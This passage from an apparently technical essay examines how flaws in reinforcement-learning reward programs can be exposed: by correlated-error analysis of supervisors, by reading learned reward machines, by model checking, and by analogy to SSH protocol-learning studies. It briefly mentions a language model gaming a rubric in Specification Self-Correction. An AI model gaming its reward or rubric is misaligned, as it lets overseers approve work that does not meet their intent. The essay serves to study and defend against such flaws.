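These results hold more generally. Under Boltzmann rationality, a wrong β never changes how the inferred reward ranks policies. In any environment where actions affect what happens next, a wrong discount factor or a wrong belief about the effects of actions can change even which policy is best. Other mistakes distort only part of the ranking. If the designer took her favourite route 90% of the time and otherwise picked one of the other two options at random, the program would still identify her favourite. But it would assign an unsigned letter no more value than an undelivered one, which would matter on a day when the manager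 was away.

PBRR also depends on a behavioural model. The PBRR paper cites evidence that when people compare short clips, they judge how good the decisions were rather than how much reward each clip contains. This is one reason PBRR compares complete trajectories in most tests.

### When flawed sources can correct each other

The regress would be fatal if a correction had to come from a perfect source. But two imperfect sources can expose each other's mistakes if they make different ones. Suppose a reward program is wrong about whether a signature matters in 5% of offices, and a supervisor is wrong about it in 10%. How much she helps depends on how often they are wrong together:

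| | Independent mistakes | Mostly shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Program wrong | 5% | 5% |
| Supervisor wrong | 10% | 10% |
| Both wrong | 0.5% | 4% |
| They disagree | 14% | 7% |
| Share of program errors that a disagreement exposes | 90% | 20% |

If their mistakes are independent, the supervisor exposes nine out of ten of the program's errors, even though she is wrong twice as often as the program. If they mostly share their mistakes, perhaps because both rely on the same incomplete instructions, she exposes only one in five. Sharing mistakes also halves the number of disagreements, so the program would look more reliable to anyone who counted only those.

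After a disagreement exposes an error, a method must still decide which source to correct. In the first column, the supervisor is wrong in about two thirds of the disagreements. A method that always followed her judgment, as PBRR roughly does, would raise the error rate from 5% to 10%. AdvisoRL instead deletes the user's advice, so it always keeps the reward. A third independent source would help more. If it is wrong 10% of the time, a majority of the three is wrong in only 1.9% of offices. Everitt and colleagues rely on the same principle when they take a vote among reports from different places.

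Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested a small version of this reply. Their robot had two terrain sensors whose readings always matched on the training map, so the designer's reward could rely on either one. On the new map, lava registered as grass on one sensor and as the target on the other. The robot could not tell which reading was right, but it planned for the worst case and went to a target that registered as one on both sensors. The disagreement was enough to protect the robot because a safe alternative existed. If lava had registered as the target on both sensors, the robot would have had no warning.

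Several of the methods above are vulnerable to shared errors. In PBRR, the same person may write the reward and supply the preferences. If she forgot to include d, she will probably notice when she sees an unsigned letter. But if she wrongly believes that letters need no signature, her preferences will agree with her program, and the L⁺ term will discourage changes to the reward. The experiments couldn't reveal this weakness because the simulated preferences came from the intended reward. In Specification Self-Correction, one language model games the rubric, critiques its answer and rewrites the rubric, so a gap in its knowledge can affect every step.

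Agreement between two sources can't show that their mistakes are independent, since shared errors also produce agreement. A designer has to judge independence by where the evidence comes from. A second program written from the same instructions would probably miss the signature again. It would be better to check whether recipients send unsigned letters back, even if only some do.

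## Can a person find the flaw by reading the learned reward machine?

A defender of counterexample loops can accept that they learn a flawed reward accurately and reply that this is useful, because the agent ends up with a description of the flaw that people can check. In the office where the program forgets d, JIRP arrives at a two-state machine. Written out in full, it has six entries:

| Machine state | Event b | Event c | Event d |
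|---|---|---|---|
| No letter yet | move to "letter printed", reward 0 | stay, reward 0 | stay, reward 0 |
| Letter printed | stay, reward 0 | reward 1, episode ends | stay, reward 0 |

The column for d contains no reward and no change of state, so visiting the manager's desk doesn't affect the reward. A designer who wants signed letters could notice this quickly. An ordinary q-learner would spread the same flaw over hundreds of numbers, since a grid of 108 cells with four actions has 432 q-values even without memory of past events.

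The designer could also read the reward program, and should if it is only ten lines long. The learned machine is more useful when the program is very long, or when the rewards come from a closed product, a sensor or human graders. It also describes the rewards in terms of the labels, which are events she already has names for.

### Checking the machine against a requirement

A *model checker* is a program that tests whether every possible run of a finite-state machine meets a stated requirement. In linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences, "no payment before d" becomes

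G (reward > 0 → O d)

where G means "at every step" and O means "now or at some earlier step". To test this, the checker has to keep track of the machine's state and of whether d has occurred, which gives four combinations:

| Machine state | Has d occurred? | Shortest way there | Reward for c | Requirement met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No letter yet | no | start | 0 | yes |
| No letter yet | yes | d | 0 | yes |
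| Letter printed | no | b | 1 | no |
| Letter printed | yes | b, d | 1 | yes |

The checker reports the route b, c as a violation. The designer can then send the agent along that route. If the program returns a reward of 1, the flaw is in the program; otherwise, it is in the learned machine.

This requirement would miss other flaws. A program that rewards the sequence d, b, c meets it, even though the agent visits the manager before printing anything. The stricter formula G (reward > 0 → O (d ∧ O b)) rules that program out. A program that also requires a stop at e meets both formulas, because they forbid some rewards but don't require any. To catch this flaw, the designer needs to require a reward of 1 at c once the agent has visited b and then d.

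Together, these requirements almost completely specify the intended reward, and a designer who can specify it could use her own rule as the reward program. Checking is therefore most useful when she can state only part of what she wants, or when someone else writes the requirements.

AdvisoRL already comes close to this check, since it detects when a trace violates the user's advice, but it then deletes the advice. With little extra work, it could also show the user the trace so that she could decide whether the advice or the program was wrong.

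### What learned machines exposed in network protocols

The papers on JIRP and AdvisoRL don't report model checking the machines they learn, but software engineers have model-checked other learned machines for years. According to the survey *Model Learning* (2019), Doron Peled was the first to combine learning with model checking, under the name *black box checking*. In *Combining Model Learning and Model Checking to Analyze TCP Implementations* (2016), Fiterău-Broştean, Janssen and Vaandrager did this for TCP, a protocol for delivering data reliably between computers. They learned models of the Linux, Windows and FreeBSD implementations, checked what could happen when these interact, and found several departures from the standard.

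In *Model Learning and Model Checking of SSH Implementations*, Fiterău-Broştean, Lenaerts and colleagues (2017) examined three servers for SSH, the protocol people use to log in to remote computers securely, without looking at the servers' code. Their learner chose sequences of abstract messages, such as "request new keys". A translator turned these into network packets and turned the replies back into abstract messages. The learner used the replies to build and revise a hypothesis about the server, much as AFRAI-RL uses rewards. Both methods descend from Angluin's L*.

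| Server | Messages the learner could send | States learned | Transitions (states × messages) | Hypotheses built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSH | 21 | 31 | 651 | 4 |
| Bitvise | 12 | 65 | 780 | 15 |
| DropBear | 12 | 29 | 348 | 8 |

The researchers then wrote requirements from the SSH standard in temporal logic and tested them with the model checker NuSMV. Under one requirement, a server must not grant access to its login service until the key exchange steps have taken place in order. Its formula has the same shape as the stricter office formula, with one O nested inside another.

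All three servers met the security requirements, but *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (2025) notes that each violated at least one functional requirement. DropBear, for example, answered a request to close a channel with the wrong type of message. After a successful login, OpenSSH and Bitvise replied to further login requests, which the standard recommends ignoring. These faults are minor, and Fiterău-Broştean and colleagues consider it debatable whether the extra replies are acceptable.

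A newer study, *Finding SSH Strict Key Exchange Violations by State Learning* (Bäumer, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), found much more serious flaws. The researchers learned 33 machines from ten SSH servers and compared them with a recent rule that forbids unnecessary messages during connection setup. Seven servers broke the rule, and two had critical vulnerabilities. For the server that comes with the programming platform Erlang, the learned machine changed state after a message that should have ended the connection. The researchers investigated this and found that an attacker could run code on the server without logging in, a flaw with an estimated severity of 10 out of 10.

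For some servers, including one of the two with critical vulnerabilities, the learning never converged, so the researchers stopped it after an hour and analysed the last hypothesis. This worked because they could confirm a suspected violation by repeating the messages on the real server. A designer could likewise use an unfinished reward machine to find flaws, as long as she tries each suspicious route. But an unfinished machine that passes every check is weak evidence that the program is sound.

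These studies are good evidence that learned machines can expose real faults, though conditions were easier than they would be for most agents. The learner could send almost any message at any time, whereas the office agent has to walk to the post room to find out what reward c gives. The researchers could also take requirements from a published standard, though Fiterău-Broştean and colleagues found parts of it unclear and sometimes had to rely on their own interpretation.

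### Events without a label

A reward machine can only contain events that have labels, and Neider and colleagues assume that experts choose these labels according to what matters for the task. If the designer who left d out of the reward program also chose the labels, she may have left d out of them too. The learned machine would then have no column for d, and she couldn't write "no payment before d" as a formula for the model checker. She might still notice that nothing in the machine corresponds to a signature, but only if she thought of signatures while reading it.

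Something similar happened with SSH. In 2017, Fiterău-Broştean and colleagues left the optional "ignore" and "debug" messages out of the alphabet for two of their three servers, because servers normally disregard them and each added message slows learning. The Terrapin attack, presented in 2024, depends on injecting optional messages. Bäumer and colleagues conclude that leaving such messages out could hide details that matter for security. They write that earlier SSH studies excluded them, although the 2017 study included some for OpenSSH. Their own alphabet has 94 messages, including some that are forbidden during connection setup, and those forbidden messages led them to the flaw in the Erlang server.

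This suggests giving the agent labels for events that seem irrelevant, such as passing the manager's desk in an office where the designer believes nobody needs to sign. But the agent then has more sequences to explore, and a person has more transitions to read in the machine.

### Steps that the smallest machine leaves out

Even an event with a label may be missing from the machine. In the taxi task of Neider and colleagues, one of the agent's eight labels marks the pickup of the passenger at A, but the machine that the agent infers without advice doesn't use it:

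| Advice | Machine the agent inferred |
|---|---|
| none | reward 1 when the passenger is standing at B |
| the sequence must contain the pickup at A | move to a second state at the pickup, then reward 1 when the passenger is standing at B |

Both machines predict every reward correctly. The second one includes the pickup because the user mentioned it, not because the reward program changed. A reader of only the first machine might conclude that the program fails to check for the pickup. A model checker given the requirement "no payment before the pickup" would also report a violation, but its counterexample would have the passenger appear at B without ever getting into the taxi, which can't happen in this task.

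The designer can avoid such false alarms by giving the checker a map of the environment, so that it considers only routes the agent can take. For the office, the checker would have to examine at most 108 × 2 × 2 = 432 combinations of cell, machine state and whether d has occurred, which a computer can do quickly. JIRP doesn't learn a map, though, so somebody would have to supply one.

A map doesn't help a reader find flaws that have no effect yet. If every route from b to c in a building passes the manager's desk, the same two-state machine fits a program that checks for d and one that doesn't. The reader couldn't tell from the machine which program was running, but the difference would matter once the agent moved to a building with a route that skips the desk.

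A different kind of automaton might keep more of the steps. Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues argue in *Symbolic Task Inference in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that methods like JIRP capture the rewarded events accurately but are not ideal when the agent must first find a long series of unrewarded steps. Their algorithm, DeepSynth, learns an automaton from the sequences of events the agent experiences, including unrewarded ones. This helps the agent explore, but it could mislead an inspector, since a visit to d might appear in the automaton only because the agent happened to pass the desk, even if the program doesn't check for it.

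### Transitions that nobody has tested

The machine may also contain transitions that don't correspond to anything in the reward program. In the driving task of Xu and colleagues, the learned machine differed from the real one, though only on sequences that can't occur. The fast inference method they used takes every transition that the stored traces don't determine and sends it to an extra state with an arbitrary output. In a diagram, these transitions look the same as the ones the agent has learned from experience. If the diagram showed how many episodes had used each transition, a designer could disregard those marked zero or have the agent test them.

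Methods that learn from behaviour have a related problem. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, infer a reward machine from an optimal agent's behaviour, without seeing its rewards. They show that this can only narrow the machine down to a class of machines that lead to the same behaviour in that environment, partly because the agent doesn't visit all the transitions there.

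The designer can also miss a flaw if the agent hasn't tested the transitions that would reveal it. If an agent starts with the designer's intended machine and has so far always gone from b to d to c, its hypothesis still requires d. The designer would read it, find nothing wrong, and approve a program that rewards unsigned letters. This is the worst outcome for the defender's argument, because the check would give the designer false confidence.

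Fiterău-Broştean and colleagues reduced this risk in their protocol research with systematic tests. For each state in the learned machine, they brought the server into that state and tried every possible sequence of two messages, followed by messages that tell states apart. If a learned machine passes all these tests, it is correct unless the real machine has at least two more states. In the office, such tests would include going to b and then straight to c, which would expose the flaw. JIRP doesn't run these tests, but AFRAI-RL's queries could be adapted to do so.

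### Do people find the errors?

The two-state machine is small enough to read easily. Fiterău-Broştean and colleagues had machines with 29 to 65 states, which were too complex to inspect by hand, so they used the model checker NuSMV, which handled them easily. To make a readable diagram of the OpenSSH machine, they had to remove redundant states and combine many of the transitions. A reward machine for a complicated job could be just as large.

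Neither Xu and colleagues nor Neider and colleagues report a user study of whether people can find errors in learned reward machines. Hasanbeig and colleagues call their automata "human-interpretable", which is fair for a small graph with named events, but people can understand a graph and still overlook a missing step. A missing step is probably harder to notice than a wrong one because the graph doesn't show it. Researchers could test this by planting flaws in reward machines of different sizes and counting how many designers find, with and without a model checker. For now, the best evidence comes from protocols, where a model checker or a search program did most of the searching for flaws.

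### Where the requirement comes from

Both designers from the earlier example would get the same two-state machine from the loop. The designer who needs signed letters would see a flaw in it, while the designer whose letters need no signature would see a correct description of her task. A model checker would also give them different results, because only the first designer would enter "no payment before d". The loop does not supply that requirement, so if the first designer has forgotten about signatures, she will not find the flaw by reading the machine or by model checking it.

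A written standard can have the same gap. The original SSH standard allows a client to send an "ignore" message at any time, so a server that accepted one while setting up a connection complied with it. The Terrapin attack exploited this tolerance. Developers then introduced the stricter rule that Bäumer and colleagues tested, which forbids the same behaviour. A machine learned from a tolerant server would have looked the same before and after the change, but only a check against the new rule would have found a violation.
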